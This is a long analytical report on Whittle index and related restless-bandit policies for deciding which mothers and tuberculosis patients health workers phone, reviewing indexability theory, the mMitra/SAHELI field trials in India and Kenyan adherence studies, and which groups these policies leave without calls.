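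The failure in this example comes from the third state, which lets one call change how many calls she will need for the rest of her time in the programme. The reward depends on both the call and the state, but this does not cause the failure, because in a two-state model such rewards would shift the advantage up or down without changing its slope.

### Where indexability is still in question

Some versions of the maternal health model add "sleeping" states, which a woman passes through for some weeks after a call so that the programme does not phone her again too soon. The two-state proof does not cover these versions. Each call is now followed by weeks in which she is certain not to be called. Such weeks caused the problem in the fork example, but they do not necessarily cause a failure here. The same uncertainty applies to any other model with more than two states.

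The general guarantees of indexability are narrow. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2020), in *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits*, prove that every arm is indexable if the discount factor γ is below 0.5. This follows from the slope formula, because at most 1/(1 − γ) discounted no-call weeks can be gained from next week on, and γ times that is less than 1 when γ is below 0.5. But with γ = 0.5, a week two months away counts for less than half a percent of this one, which makes no sense for a two-year programme. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan also prove indexability for restart models, but these assume that a call leads to the same probabilities for next week whatever state the person was in, so the result doesn't cover people who respond differently when they have lapsed.

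A programme can test whether its model is indexable. Gast and colleagues' algorithm checks any discounted arm with finitely many states, and returns the indices only if they exist. Their implementation took less than a second on an arm with 1,000 states. A maternal health model with a few sleeping states is much smaller, so its designers don't have to assume it is indexable.

### Patients observed only when contacted

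That test does not directly cover a patient whose state the health worker learns only by contacting her. Between contacts, the programme has only a "belief", the probability that she is still taking her medicine, which can be any number from 0 to 1. This belief changes over time and collapses to certainty at the next contact, so Mate and colleagues named such models collapsing bandits in 2020. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* reports that their indexability results require assumptions about the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and do not hold as the discount factor approaches 1.

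Researchers have often proved indexability in these models only for planners who heavily discount future rewards. *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits* (2016) proves it for arms with two hidden states when the discount factor is below 1/3 and further conditions hold. The paper suggests that this limit may come from the method of proof rather than from the arms.

Most proofs follow a route that Niño-Mora describes in his 2023 review. The first step is to show that, for every payment, the best plan is to call the patient when the probability that she has stopped her medicine is above some cut-off, and otherwise leave her alone. This is called a threshold policy. The second step is to find the cut-off for each payment and show that it only moves up as the payment rises. The index at a given belief is then the payment whose cut-off equals that belief. Niño-Mora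 notes that authors often assume or conjecture the first step because they cannot prove it.

His own method, based on partial conservation laws, avoids proving that step separately. For a patient with a hidden state, it requires three things:

- Under every threshold policy, calling the patient now must lead to more calls in total than not calling her now.
- The extra adherence gained per extra call must rise steadily with the probability that she has stopped.
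- As the cut-off moves, the changes in total adherence and total calls must match that ratio.

If all three conditions hold, threshold policies are optimal, the patient is indexable, and the ratio is her Whittle index. Divya's fork violates the first, because calling her now would reduce her total calls.

Niño-Mora and Pellitero García used this method to prove indexability for treatment adherence at every discount factor γ below 1. They found that calling a patient now always adds at least 1 − γ discounted calls to her total. The proof assumes that every contact restores adherence at once and that 1 − p is greater than q, where p is the chance of lapsing and q is the chance of recovering unaided. Under these assumptions, a contacted patient is more likely to be adherent next time than one who has lapsed and been left alone.

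In their formula, if the belief stays the same, a higher chance of lapsing (p) lowers the index until p reaches the probability that the patient has already stopped, and never raises it. A higher chance of recovering unaided (q) can move the index either way. For a patient with p = 0.10 and a 30% probability of having stopped, with γ = 0.9 and one unit of reward for each adherent period, the index is 0.59 if she almost never recovers unaided, 0.75 if q is 0.23, and 0.47 if q is 0.50. A higher q raises the index at first because the benefit of a call lasts longer: more periods pass before the probability that she has stopped returns to 30%. Beyond a certain point, the call becomes less valuable because she would probably have recovered without it.

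*Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits*, from October 2026, extends the theory to patients with three levels of health. Its condition for indexability is $\gamma^2 D\le 2(1-\gamma)$, where D is the largest average distance between the planner's belief after a call and its prediction without one, on a scale from 0 to 2. The condition holds for every possible D only if γ is at most 0.62. At γ = 0.9, D must be below 0.25, equivalent to shifting about 12 percentage points of probability from one state to another. The guarantee excludes calls that reveal or change a lot, which are the calls a health programme most wants to make.

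The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper's illustration uses γ = 0.99, so D would have to be about 0.02 to meet the condition. Its transition probabilities give a D of at least 0.6, yet the region where not calling is optimal still grows when the payment rises from 0.4 to 0.5. This is encouraging, but comparing two payments doesn't prove that the region never shrinks as the payment rises.

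A Whittle index is even harder to obtain when a program can choose between types of contact, such as a call or a home visit. Meshram and Kaza (2025), in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, conclude that for patients with more than two hidden states and more than two possible actions, the classical Whittle index cannot be obtained without strong assumptions. They use other heuristics instead.

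### An index that exists can still perform badly

Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle*, built examples in which every arm is indexable but the index policy still does badly. In the simplest example, half the patients are "greedy", half are "reliable", and the programme can call half of all patients each week. Anyone who isn't called in the first week drops out for good. A greedy patient who is called that week engages for one week and then leaves, whatever the programme does. A reliable patient stays engaged for as long as the calls continue, but each of her engaged weeks is worth slightly less than a greedy patient's, say 0.99 instead of 1.

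The sensible plan is to call the reliable patients every week. The index policy instead calls the greedy patients, because their index is γ and the reliable patients' index is 0.99γ. By the third week, everyone has dropped out. With γ = 0.95, the best plan yields about 20 times as much reward as the index policy.

The index fails here because it assumes that calls are equally scarce every week. Under that assumption, a reliable patient who needs one call for each engaged week ranks no higher than a greedy patient who needs one call for a single engaged week. The index doesn't account for the fact that once the greedy patients have left, nobody else needs the later calls, so the reliable patient can receive them without taking calls from anyone else.

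That example makes the extreme assumption that dropping out is permanent. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a version in which patients can return. The index policy earned 7.33, while the best policy would earn at least 8.65, again with γ = 0.95. When they made returning and other changes of state rarer, the figures were 3.04 and at least 9.32. The classical guarantee for the index concerns the long run, and these populations settled too slowly for the long run to matter much.

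Their alternative, the mean-field policy, plans for groups instead of individuals. It assumes that the number of people in each cluster and state changes by exactly the expected amount, which is nearly true in large groups. A linear programme then finds the best schedule of calls for the whole period. The policy carries out the current week's calls, then solves the programme again the next week using the observed results. The method does not need indexability, and the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the population grows, as long as the number of clusters stays small.

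Ghosh and colleagues compared the two policies in a simulation based on mMitra's records, with 96,158 women in 40 clusters and 1,000 calls a week. The mean-field policy's average reward was about 200 higher than the index policy's, a difference they describe as about 20% more engaged women per call. All the women in this simulation were indexable because they had two observed states, yet the index policy still missed a good deal of engagement that a better plan could have produced with the same number of calls.

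A failure of this kind can deny calls to people who should get them even by the programme's own standard, as happened to the reliable patients. Better planning would then raise the total and reach those people too. It would not help the hard-to-reach women in the three-group example, because the index policy already achieves the best long-run total there and the mean-field policy pursues the same objective.

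### What researchers have proved since

Newer theorems have removed several of the conditions that Weber and Weiss needed. One family of policies replaces the Whittle index with priorities taken from a linear programme for the loosened budget. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024), this family includes the Whittle policy and does not require indexability, but its guarantee still requires the population to settle at the same mix from any starting point. Other recent policies do not need that condition either.

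When the population does settle, such rankings can perform extremely well. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* cites results showing that the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of arms grows, under further technical conditions, including a well-behaved solution to the linear programme.

*Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) covers programmes that can call each person at most once. It gives an index policy that does not require indexability and whose average loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the programme's size.

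All of these theorems compare a policy's total with the best possible total. None of them gives any particular person or group a call.

### A near-optimal policy that never calls the most fragile patients

An index can be well defined and nearly optimal and still neglect a whole group, as in one case that Niño-Mora and Pellitero García simulated. It has 100 patients and 5 calls per round, with γ = 0.99. Ninety patients are steady, with a 5% chance of lapsing each round, and ten are fragile, with a 35% chance. In both groups, a lapsed patient has a 1% chance of recovering unaided.

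Their formulas give a fragile patient an index of at most 2.73, even when she is certain to have stopped taking her medicine. If all five calls in each round go to steady patients, each steady patient is called every 18 rounds. By the time her next call is due, the probability that she has stopped is 56%, and her index is about 4.2. A fragile patient therefore never reaches the top five. In the long run, steady patients are adherent 68% of the time and fragile patients 3%.

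Every call to the fragile patients works, so they are not hard to reach. They rank low because the benefit wears off quickly. The index provably exists in this model. In all 720 simulated cases with two types of patient, including this one, the index policy came within 1.34% of an upper bound on the best possible total.

Calling everyone in turn would give each patient a call every 20 rounds. By the same formulas, the fragile patients would be adherent 16% of the time instead of 3%, and the average number of adherent patients would fall from 61.9 to 61.0.

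## Who was called in India's maternal health programme, and with what results?

The fragile patients who never got a call were simulated, but in India's mMitra programme, ARMMAN's health workers phoned real women from lists that an index policy produced. They did this first in a seven-week trial in 2021 and then every week from April 2022. The researchers who built the system have published results on engagement, the income and schooling of the women called, and what some mothers did after giving birth.

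### How mMitra works

ARMMAN started mMitra in 2013, and the programme has reached more than three million women in nine states, according to ARMMAN's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2025). Health workers enrol women at hospitals or door to door. They ask about age, schooling, household income, number of children and stage of pregnancy, and note who in the family owns the phone. Each woman chooses a language and a time of day for her messages. The system tries nine times to deliver each message, according to ARMMAN's *mMITRA* page. A woman who needs help can ring the programme and hang up, and a health worker will call her back.

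The average message lasts about a minute, so the 30-second threshold for engagement amounts to about half of one message a week. A woman who hears every message to the end counts the same as a woman who hears half of one. A woman who hangs up and a woman whose husband has taken the phone to work are also both classed as "not engaged", because the definition doesn't include the reason for not listening.

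### The 2021 field study

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women who had registered in February and March 2021 into three groups of nearly equal size. For seven weeks, health workers made about 225 calls a week to the women with the highest Whittle indices in the first group, and the same number by round robin in the second. They initiated no calls to the third group. All the women kept getting the recorded messages and could still ask for a call back. The health workers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

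Engagement usually declines over time, so Mate and colleagues measured how much of the decline each policy prevented. Each week they counted how many fewer women were engaged than at the start, and added up these "engagement drops" over the seven weeks.

| | No calls | Round robin | Index policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops over seven weeks | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |
| Reduction compared with no calls | | 5.2% (p = 0.740) | 32.0% (p = 0.044) |
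| Reduction compared with round robin | | | 28.3% (p = 0.098) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the policies were equally effective. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the index policy did significantly better than no calls, but round robin did not. The difference between the index policy and round robin is not significant at 0.05, though Mate and colleagues count it as significant at 0.1. The fact that only the index policy did significantly better than no calls doesn't show that it is better than round robin, because the two results could differ by chance. The evidence that it matters whom the health workers call is therefore weaker than the evidence that calling the women on the index list helps.

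The percentages also look large because they are shares of the decline in engagement. The index policy prevented 622 engagement drops, so about 89 more women, or 1.2% of the group, were engaged in an average week. Each call under the index policy added an average of about 0.4 engaged weeks within the study period, compared with 0.06 under round robin.

A later trial, described by Verma and colleagues in 2026, gave a more mixed result. It had three groups of 3,000 women, and two of the groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks. A Whittle index chose whom to call in both, but the transition probabilities were estimated differently. One method aimed for accurate predictions, as in 2021, and its list reduced engagement drops by 10% compared with no calls. The other trained the prediction model directly on how well the resulting calls would work, and its list reduced drops by 31%. The first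 list prevented 181 drops with 1,800 calls, about a quarter as many per call as in 2021. The trial had no round robin group, so it can't show whether the first list was better than calling women in turn.

### Whom the index policy picked

In the first week, the index policy selected women for calls from four of the 40 clusters, while round robin selected women from 20. Sixty of the women on the index list came from one cluster. In the second week, the index list included women from seven clusters. The policy consistently favoured clusters whose members had a high estimated chance of being engaged after a call.

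In the first week, all the women selected by the index policy had stopped listening, compared with 64% of those selected by round robin. The other 36% of round-robin calls went to women who were already engaged. By week seven, 31.2% of the non-listeners on the first index list were engaged, compared with 13.7% of those round robin had selected. This difference doesn't measure the effect of a call, because the lists contained different kinds of women and some on the index list might have returned anyway. Comparing the whole groups gives better evidence, because women were randomly assigned to them.

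The index policy did send calls to women who had stopped listening, but it chose the ones who seemed likely to respond. Mate and colleagues estimate that 48% of the women in the study had less than a 20% chance of returning in any week without a call. In a group of 7,668, that is about 3,700 women, and the health workers made only about 1,600 calls in seven weeks. Even if each call had gone to a different one of these women, about 2,100 would have received none.

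Any policy with that budget would have left most of them out for those seven weeks. Round robin would eventually have reached every woman, whereas the index policy does not guarantee that a woman in a low-ranking cluster will ever be called. The published cluster counts cover only the first two weeks, so it is hard to judge how far down the ranking the index policy would eventually have gone.

### SAHELI in weekly use

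ARMMAN began using the system routinely in April 2022, under the name SAHELI. By 2023, about 20,000 women were joining each month, and calls were limited to 1,000 a week (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*). At the start of each week the system produced a list of women to call, and an app divided it at random among the health workers, who tried each number up to three times.

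After each call, the system excluded the woman from further calls for a "sleeping period", initially three weeks. In pilot tests, a first call brought back 30% of the women who weren't listening, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%. ARMMAN therefore extended the sleeping period to 12 weeks. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the time of a trial in 2024, the system allowed only one call per woman.

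This rule prevents the extreme concentration seen in the tuberculosis simulations. In the three-group example, a 12-week sleeping period would also bring calls to the hard-to-reach women, because the policy would soon run out of responsive women to call. Eight calls a week make 104 in 13 weeks, enough to phone all 100 women once. A sleeping period can therefore act as a floor if there are enough calls for everyone.

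SAHELI had far fewer calls per woman. In 13 weeks, the health workers could make 13,000 calls, while about 60,000 new women joined. Even if no woman was called twice, only about a fifth of them could get a call, and SAHELI used the index to select them.

To measure the effect in routine use, the researchers followed 5,000 women in the SAHELI group for 12 weeks and compared them with a holdout group of 5,000 whom health workers didn't phone. The two groups had similar backgrounds and the same number of engaged women at the start. The SAHELI group had 328 fewer engagement drops than the holdout group's 1,075, a reduction of 30.5%. This is close to the result of the 2021 study.

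The 2023 paper also reports 46.4% "additional content exposure", which means that total listening time fell 46.4% less in the SAHELI group than in the holdout group, not that listening rose by 46%. Listening time fell by 127,711 seconds in the holdout group, and the SAHELI group listened for 59,336 seconds more than the holdout group. That difference is about 12 seconds per woman over three months. The women who got a call must have gained more than this on average, because the 12 seconds are spread over everyone in the group.

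The women who had listened least in the month before the study gained the most. In the lowest quarter, listening time rose by 69 seconds per woman in the SAHELI group and by 30 seconds in the holdout group. This is good evidence that the index policy does not mainly help women who already listen a lot. But a quarter of the group is 1,250 women, and the average gain could come from a few hundred who got calls while the rest got none.

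In 2023 the researchers reported that SAHELI had reached 130,000 women and was on course for a million by the end of the year. Dasgupta and colleagues put the number served by 2024 at 350,000. "Served" probably includes women whom the system scored but health workers never phoned. At 1,000 calls a week, the health workers would have made about 140,000 calls between April 2022 and the end of 2024, so unless the budget grew a great deal, more than half of the 350,000 women never got a call.

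The health workers may not have known how the system chose whom to call. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of them told interviewers the team was now targeting "those who need this call the most". But the index ranks women by how much a call is expected to achieve. A woman in great need would be missing from the list if a call seemed unlikely to help her, and a health worker who saw only the list would have no reason to notice.

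### Did the system pass over poorer women?

The same researchers compared the women selected for calls with everyone enrolled. Women with no formal education were 5.5% of those selected and 2.8% of those enrolled. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40% of those selected and about 30% of those enrolled. On these figures, SAHELI favoured women with less income and schooling, as ARMMAN had wanted.

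This counts against the simple claim that the algorithm neglects the poor. It also shows that being poor is different from being hard to reach in the sense that matters to the index. The system used schooling and income to predict how women would behave, and it evidently predicted that many of the less educated women would respond well to a call.

However, nothing in the objective gives extra weight to poorer women. Their larger share of the calls is a by-product of the estimates and could disappear if the estimates changed. Verma and colleagues (2022) mention adding such a priority to the objective as possible future work.

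A group can also be over-represented while most of its members get no call. If one woman in five gets a call and women without schooling are selected at twice the average rate, about 40% of them get one and 60% don't. The check compares averages for large groups, so it can't show whether the same kinds of women within those groups always miss out. ARMMAN records who in the family owns the phone, which is probably a better guide than income to who is hard to reach, but the published comparison covers only education and income.

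ARMMAN deliberately doesn't record caste or religion for mMitra because they are sensitive. This protects the women's privacy and keeps the information out of the model, but it also means nobody can check whether calls are going to women of every caste and religion. The gap matters because pregnant women from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (official categories for historically disadvantaged groups), religious minorities and migrant families have more high-risk conditions and worse outcomes, according to ARMMAN's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026). ARMMAN plans to break down its programmes' results by caste, class, religion, age and tribal status.

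Finally, the check counts the women the system selected. A woman on the list may miss all three call attempts, or answer and engage no more than before. To find out whether poorer women benefited as much as others, the researchers would have to compare the change in engagement within each income and education group with that in the holdout group.

### Women removed before anyone is scored

An eligibility filter excluded some women before the system computed any index, so they had no chance of a call. SAHELI left out every woman who had not listened to any recorded message in the previous six weeks. The 2024 trial required a woman to have answered at least one message in the previous four weeks.

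ARMMAN had practical reasons. Some registered phone numbers were wrong or out of service, and some of the women registered were not pregnant. Calling these numbers would waste the health workers' time. Six weeks without contact is also fairly strong evidence of a problem with the number, because with at least one message a week and nine tries for each, it can mean more than 50 failed attempts.

The two-state model almost requires a rule of this kind, because it does not include how long a woman has been silent. Without one, the system would put a disconnected number near the top of the list if it belonged to a woman in a high-ranking cluster, and waste a call on it.

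But a dead number looks the same in the records as a working phone on which a woman can't receive the messages. Her husband may carry it during the hours when they come, or she may have moved to a place with poor signal. A health worker might be able to solve these problems. The researchers asked women about calls they had received a year earlier, and 134 remembered the details. Of these, 28 said the call had helped them listen more regularly because the health worker had corrected the delivery date, the time slot or the phone number. Four others gave the answer "Have not asked my wife", so their husbands must have picked up.

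Because of the filter, women who are completely cut off by a wrong number or time slot do not get this kind of help. They can still ask for a call back, but only if they have a phone to hand and know about the service. In the 2021 study, women requested fewer than a tenth as many calls as health workers initiated.

The filters removed 14,483 of the 34,453 women registered for the 2024 trial, or 42%, as inactive. These included women who no longer received the messages and women who hadn't answered any. Finding out how many had a dead number and how many had a working phone they couldn't use would take a different kind of contact, such as a visit or a call at another time of day.

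The four-week rule would exclude about a quarter of subscribers to Kilkari, a much larger government programme that ARMMAN also runs. ARMMAN reports that 74% of Kilkari subscribers answered at least one call a month in 2023-24.

Researchers know more about women who answer but rarely listen than about women who never answer, because there is a record of how long they listen. Nishtala and colleagues found that about 40% of enrolled women failed to listen for more than 30 seconds in half of the calls they answered. These women pass a filter based on answering, so the index policy can consider them.

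One alternative is to treat unanswered calls as a problem of timing. ARMMAN (2025) has worked with Google on a model that predicts the best time to phone Kilkari subscribers from their past answering and listening. This should help women who answer only occasionally. For a woman who has never answered, the programme would first have to try different times, because there are no answered calls in her own record to predict from.

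Changing the objective or improving the index would not help women whom the filter removes. A guaranteed minimum number of calls would help them only if it also covered women outside the eligible pool.

### Did the calls change what mothers did?

Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether listening led to better health among the 34,453 women, who had registered between October and December 2023. They grouped the women into three cohorts by month of registration and randomly split each cohort into two arms with similar stages of pregnancy and listening habits. In one arm, the index policy selected women, and health workers phoned each of them once between February and April 2024.

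For the other arm, the system listed the women it would have selected, but nobody phoned them. Comparing the two lists is fairer than comparing the women who were called with everybody else, because the index policy picks an unusual set of women. From June to October, interviewers asked women on both lists about their health and their babies, without knowing which arm each woman was in. The researchers then paired women who were in the same cohort and had nearly identical Whittle indices.

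| Answer in the survey | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The gains in calcium and iron would be valuable if they are real, since women often stop taking supplements after giving birth. Only the calcium result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

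Dasgupta and colleagues present the third result as an improvement in knowledge, but their scoring makes this doubtful. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew their baby's weight. The researchers then scored any reported weight of 2.5 kg or more as "correct", so the score reflects how heavy the babies were. Either the calls led to heavier babies, which would be a remarkable effect for one phone call, or the two groups of women differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

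There are other reasons for caution. The survey had 23 questions, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and there were two. The table also covers only the first two cohorts. The researchers found no significant difference in the third, which had more than a third of the registered women. They suggest that these women already listened so much that a call could add little. This is plausible, but they seem to have come up with it after seeing the results.

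The trial also lost most of its participants along the way.

| Stage | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 34,453 in both arms together | |
| Still active | 19,970 in both arms together | |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | does not apply |
| Gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Completed the survey | 701 | 850 |

Some of these losses were deliberate. The health workers could call only some of the active women, and the researchers left out women who had given birth before the calls because the survey was about life after delivery. The loss at the third stage is more troublesome because it affects only one arm. The researchers removed women who had missed the health worker's call, but they couldn't remove the equivalent women from the other arm, since nobody had phoned them. The women who remained in the called arm had all answered the phone, and such women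 may be more likely to take their supplements even without a call.

Dasgupta and colleagues deliberately left out women who never got the message, because including them would dilute the measured effect of a call. Including them does dilute the effect, but it keeps the two arms comparable. An earlier study in the same programme kept these women in the analysis and found no conclusive effect on health behaviour, although its questions and matching method also differed. Pairing women by Whittle index doesn't make the arms comparable, because two women with the same index can differ in how often they can get to the phone.

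If a fifth of the women in the uncalled arm would have missed the call, this bias could explain the whole difference in calcium use only if none of those women were taking calcium, while 30.6% of the others were. That seems unlikely, especially as everyone in the final comparison had answered a survey call. But a bias of less than one percentage point would raise the p-value for calcium above 0.05. The calls may well have helped some mothers, though the trial provides only modest evidence that they did.

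Any effect applies to women who could be reached by phone, because both arms consisted of women who had recently answered a message and later took part in a telephone survey. The trial also had no group that got calls by round robin or at random, so it doesn't show whether the index policy improves health more than a simpler way of choosing whom to call.

### What became of SAHELI

The research project ended in the summer of 2025, according to Verma and colleagues (2026). By then the researchers had handed the model over to ARMMAN, which was reorganising mMitra. In Mumbai the programme has become MaMitra, which ARMMAN runs with the city government through public hospitals. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026), which covers the period to March 2026, describes both hospital desks that track high-risk pregnancies and a chatbot that answers women's questions. It doesn't mention SAHELI, and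 ARMMAN's page on mMitra describes the model in the past tense. The weekly lists have probably stopped, though neither source confirms this. ARMMAN adds that Google DeepMind is developing models for Kilkari, which will need approval from the health ministry.

The new programme gives extra attention to women with conditions such as anaemia, diabetes and high blood pressure. It selects by medical risk, whereas SAHELI selected by the expected response to a call. Women who seldom answer the phone are more likely to be noticed this way, provided they come to the hospital. But a common drawback of selecting by risk is that it flags many people. By March 2026 the programme had reached roughly 5,000 women in Pune, of whom more than 2,400 were classed as high-risk.

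ARMMAN has also begun pilot projects for Scheduled Castes and Tribes, religious minorities and migrants, working with local organisations that visit people in person. Its 2024-25 annual report describes Arti, a pregnant woman in East Delhi whose house fell within the areas of two government health centres. She didn't know which one to use, so she had registered at neither and was not on any list that an index policy could have ranked. A community worker surveying the neighbourhood helped her register, and a nurse then arranged for her to get Kilkari's calls.

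## What has been shown for tuberculosis treatment?

Tuberculosis programmes face the same choice as mMitra, but the people who get no call have more at stake. About 10.8 million people developed the disease in 2023 and 1.25 million died (Mohamed, Zary and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*). Antibiotics cure most cases, but the standard course lasts six months, and patients who miss doses are more likely to die, relapse or develop a drug-resistant strain. In clinical trials, patients who missed more than 10% of doses had roughly six times the risk of a poor outcome (Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*).

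Health workers used to watch patients swallow each dose, often at a clinic. India's programme has since moved many patients to 99DOTS, which uses phone calls to infer whether they took their pills. Each pack comes in a custom envelope with perforated flaps. When a patient takes out the day's pills, she breaks a flap and reveals a phone number she could not have guessed. She calls it for free, and the system records a dose. The call is good evidence that she opened the pack, though she may not have swallowed the pills. Health workers can also enter doses by hand after speaking to a patient.

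Prins and colleagues simulated their tuberculosis patients, as did four other studies that tested index policies with data from India or Kenya, so none of the five changed whom real health workers contacted.

### Predicting missed doses in Mumbai

Much of this work began with Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*. They had records of about 2.2 million doses for 16,975 patients at 252 health centres in Mumbai. Patients had reported two-thirds of the doses by phone, and health workers had entered the rest.

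When a patient in Mumbai had not taken her pills by the afternoon, health workers sent her a text message, then phoned, and after some days of silence perhaps visited her at home. They rarely recorded these contacts, which makes the records misleading. Suppose a patient misses a week of doses, a health worker visits her, and she then takes her pills for a week. A model trained on the raw records would learn that a bad week tends to precede a good one. It would recommend against visiting the next such patient, even though the visit caused the first patient to resume treatment.

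Killian and colleagues worked around the missing information by using the programme's dashboard, which moved patients to "high" attention when they missed four or more doses in seven days. Based on conversations in Mumbai, they assumed that only high-attention patients got home visits. They used the model to predict which of the other patients would move to high attention within a week. If that assumption is right, no home visit could occur between the prediction and the outcome, though texts and calls still could. The predictions therefore describe how patients behave while that routine contact continues.

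The study compared the model with a simple rule that flags anyone with three missed doses in the past week. At the same rate of false alarms, the model identified 248 of the patients about to move to high attention, while the rule identified 204. The model also flagged them earlier, in time to catch 360 missed doses instead of 204. The test data were a random quarter of the samples, so the model may have trained on other weeks from the same patients, which would inflate its results.

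Like risk-based selection in mMitra, the model can't estimate how much a visit would help, because the records hardly ever show who got one.

### Less accurate predictions, better visits

In a second test, Killian and colleagues planned a week of home visits for a health worker who had 100 patients and could visit one area of the city each day. A visit counted as successful if it reached a patient on or before the first day she would have missed a dose. The researchers trained one version of the model to predict these missed doses as accurately as possible. They trained the other by having the planner turn its predictions into a schedule, then adjusting the model to increase the number of successful visits.

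The second version achieved about 15% more successful visits, even though it was worse at telling patients at risk from the others. Its estimates for each area were also less correlated with the true values overall (0.46 against 0.52), but more correlated among areas where a visit could reach more than one at-risk patient (0.50 against 0.41). The health worker can visit only a few areas, so an error about an area that would never be scheduled does no harm. Training on accuracy alone gives weight to those errors too.

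The same logic disadvantages patients outside the busiest areas. The planner adds up the patients it can reach in each area, so someone who lives far from other patients at risk has little chance of a visit, and training does little to improve the model's predictions of her behaviour. Killian and colleagues also exclude patients already at high attention from the total, because health workers already know about them. That is reasonable for a tool that supplements existing visits, but if a programme used it to plan all its visits, the objective would give no weight to the patients missing the most doses.

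### Index policies on the same records

*Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (Mate, Killian and colleagues, 2020) used the Mumbai records to test a Whittle index for patients whose state the health worker learns only by contacting them. The simulations followed 100 to 500 patients over 180 days, with 10% of them called each day in the main test. With 200 patients, the paper's method performed almost identically to an earlier way of computing the index but ran in 3 seconds instead of 3,708. It also did far better than calling patients at random or choosing them by looking only one day ahead.

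The records showed each patient's habits but not the effect of a call. Mate and colleagues therefore raised the estimated chance of adherence on days with a call and lowered it on days without one, by amounts they chose, and checked that the results held for other amounts. But if the amounts are the same for everyone, as the paper's notation suggests, nearly every simulated patient responds equally well to a call, and none is hard to reach in the sense of responding weakly. The simulation can show that the index allocates calls well among such patients, but not how many real patients would rank too low to get one. The paper also doesn't report how the calls were distributed.

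A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Interventions in Public Health* (Mate, Perrault and Tambe, 2021), simulated 100 patients from the same records, with 20 calls a day. It counted the patients who fared badly, meaning those who took their medicine on fewer than 5% of days.

| Who gets the calls | Patients below 5% adherence, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 patients at random | 8.0 |
| The 20 with the largest gain next day | 12.0 |
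| The 20 highest standard Whittle indices | 9.1 |
| The 20 highest indices with a heavy penalty for very low adherence | 4.6 |
| Everyone, every day | 4.1 |

The paper's charts show a cluster of patients at zero adherence under the standard index because, according to the paper, the health worker never contacts them. Of the nine patients, about four would stay below 5% even with a call every day, so better allocation could help about five. Random calls do only slightly better than the index. In this simulation, the patients with the lowest adherence seem to need frequent calls, which an equal share would not give them. The altered index, a fairness method, uses the same 20 calls and reaches nearly all the patients who can be helped.

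Ghosh and colleagues used a different simulator of Indian tuberculosis care, in which the health worker could make a phone call or use more of the budget on a home visit. With 1,000 patients and a budget of 100, they found that their mean-field policy did significantly better than a Whittle-style index policy. They compared total reward, so the result doesn't show which patients benefited.

### Keheala in Kenya

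Keheala, a Kenyan support service, has much stronger evidence behind it, though that evidence is for the service as a whole. Patients confirm each day on a basic mobile phone that they have taken their medicine. A patient who doesn't confirm gets an automatic reminder, then a personal message after one day, and after two days a call from a "support sponsor", a local person with experience of tuberculosis treatment.

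*Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a randomised trial in Nairobi, Keheala cut unsuccessful outcomes (death, treatment failure and loss of contact) by about two-thirds compared with standard care. A second trial, from 2018 to 2020, enrolled more than 15,000 patients through 902 clinics. These trials randomised which services patients received, so they did not test different ways of choosing whom to phone.

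Baek and colleagues studied that choice in a simulation built from the second trial's records. On an average day, 210 patients had gone two days without confirming a dose, and the sponsors phoned about 26 of them. They called patients in close to random order, which helped in estimating a call's effect. But in the validation test, the model of behaviour after a call was based on about 4,500 examples, compared with 300,000 for behaviour without one.

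Baek and colleagues' policy, DecompPI, predicts how many more doses each patient will confirm over the rest of her treatment if she gets a call today, and selects the patients with the largest predicted increase. In the simulation, patients confirmed 54.2% of doses with no calls and 62.0% with 26 calls a day to randomly chosen patients. DecompPI matched the 62.0% with 12 calls a day. The researchers also tested a Whittle index learned from the same data, and reported what kind of patient each policy selected.

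| Policy, with 26 calls a day | Chance of confirming next day without a call | Added by the call | Days of treatment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random among those eligible | 18.2% | 8.8 points | 68 |
| Largest gain next day | 35.2% | 13.2 points | 92 |
| DecompPI | 22.2% | 10.6 points | 109 |
| Learned Whittle index | 12.2% | 6.9 points | 70 |

The policy using the learned index called the patients who were least likely to confirm unaided and who responded least to a call. These are the hard-to-reach patients that an index policy is expected to neglect. A low chance of returning unaided does raise a patient's index, but this result is weak evidence that a correct index would favour these patients, because the learned ranking was probably wrong in places. In simpler simulations with known probabilities, the true Whittle index and DecompPI performed almost identically, but here the learned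 index did clearly worse than DecompPI, even when both used the same 45 patient states.

DecompPI is better evidence that a policy can raise the total without harming the worst-off. Of 3,594 patients, 28 fewer confirmed under 10% of their doses with DecompPI than with random calls. The policy that looked only one day ahead increased that number.

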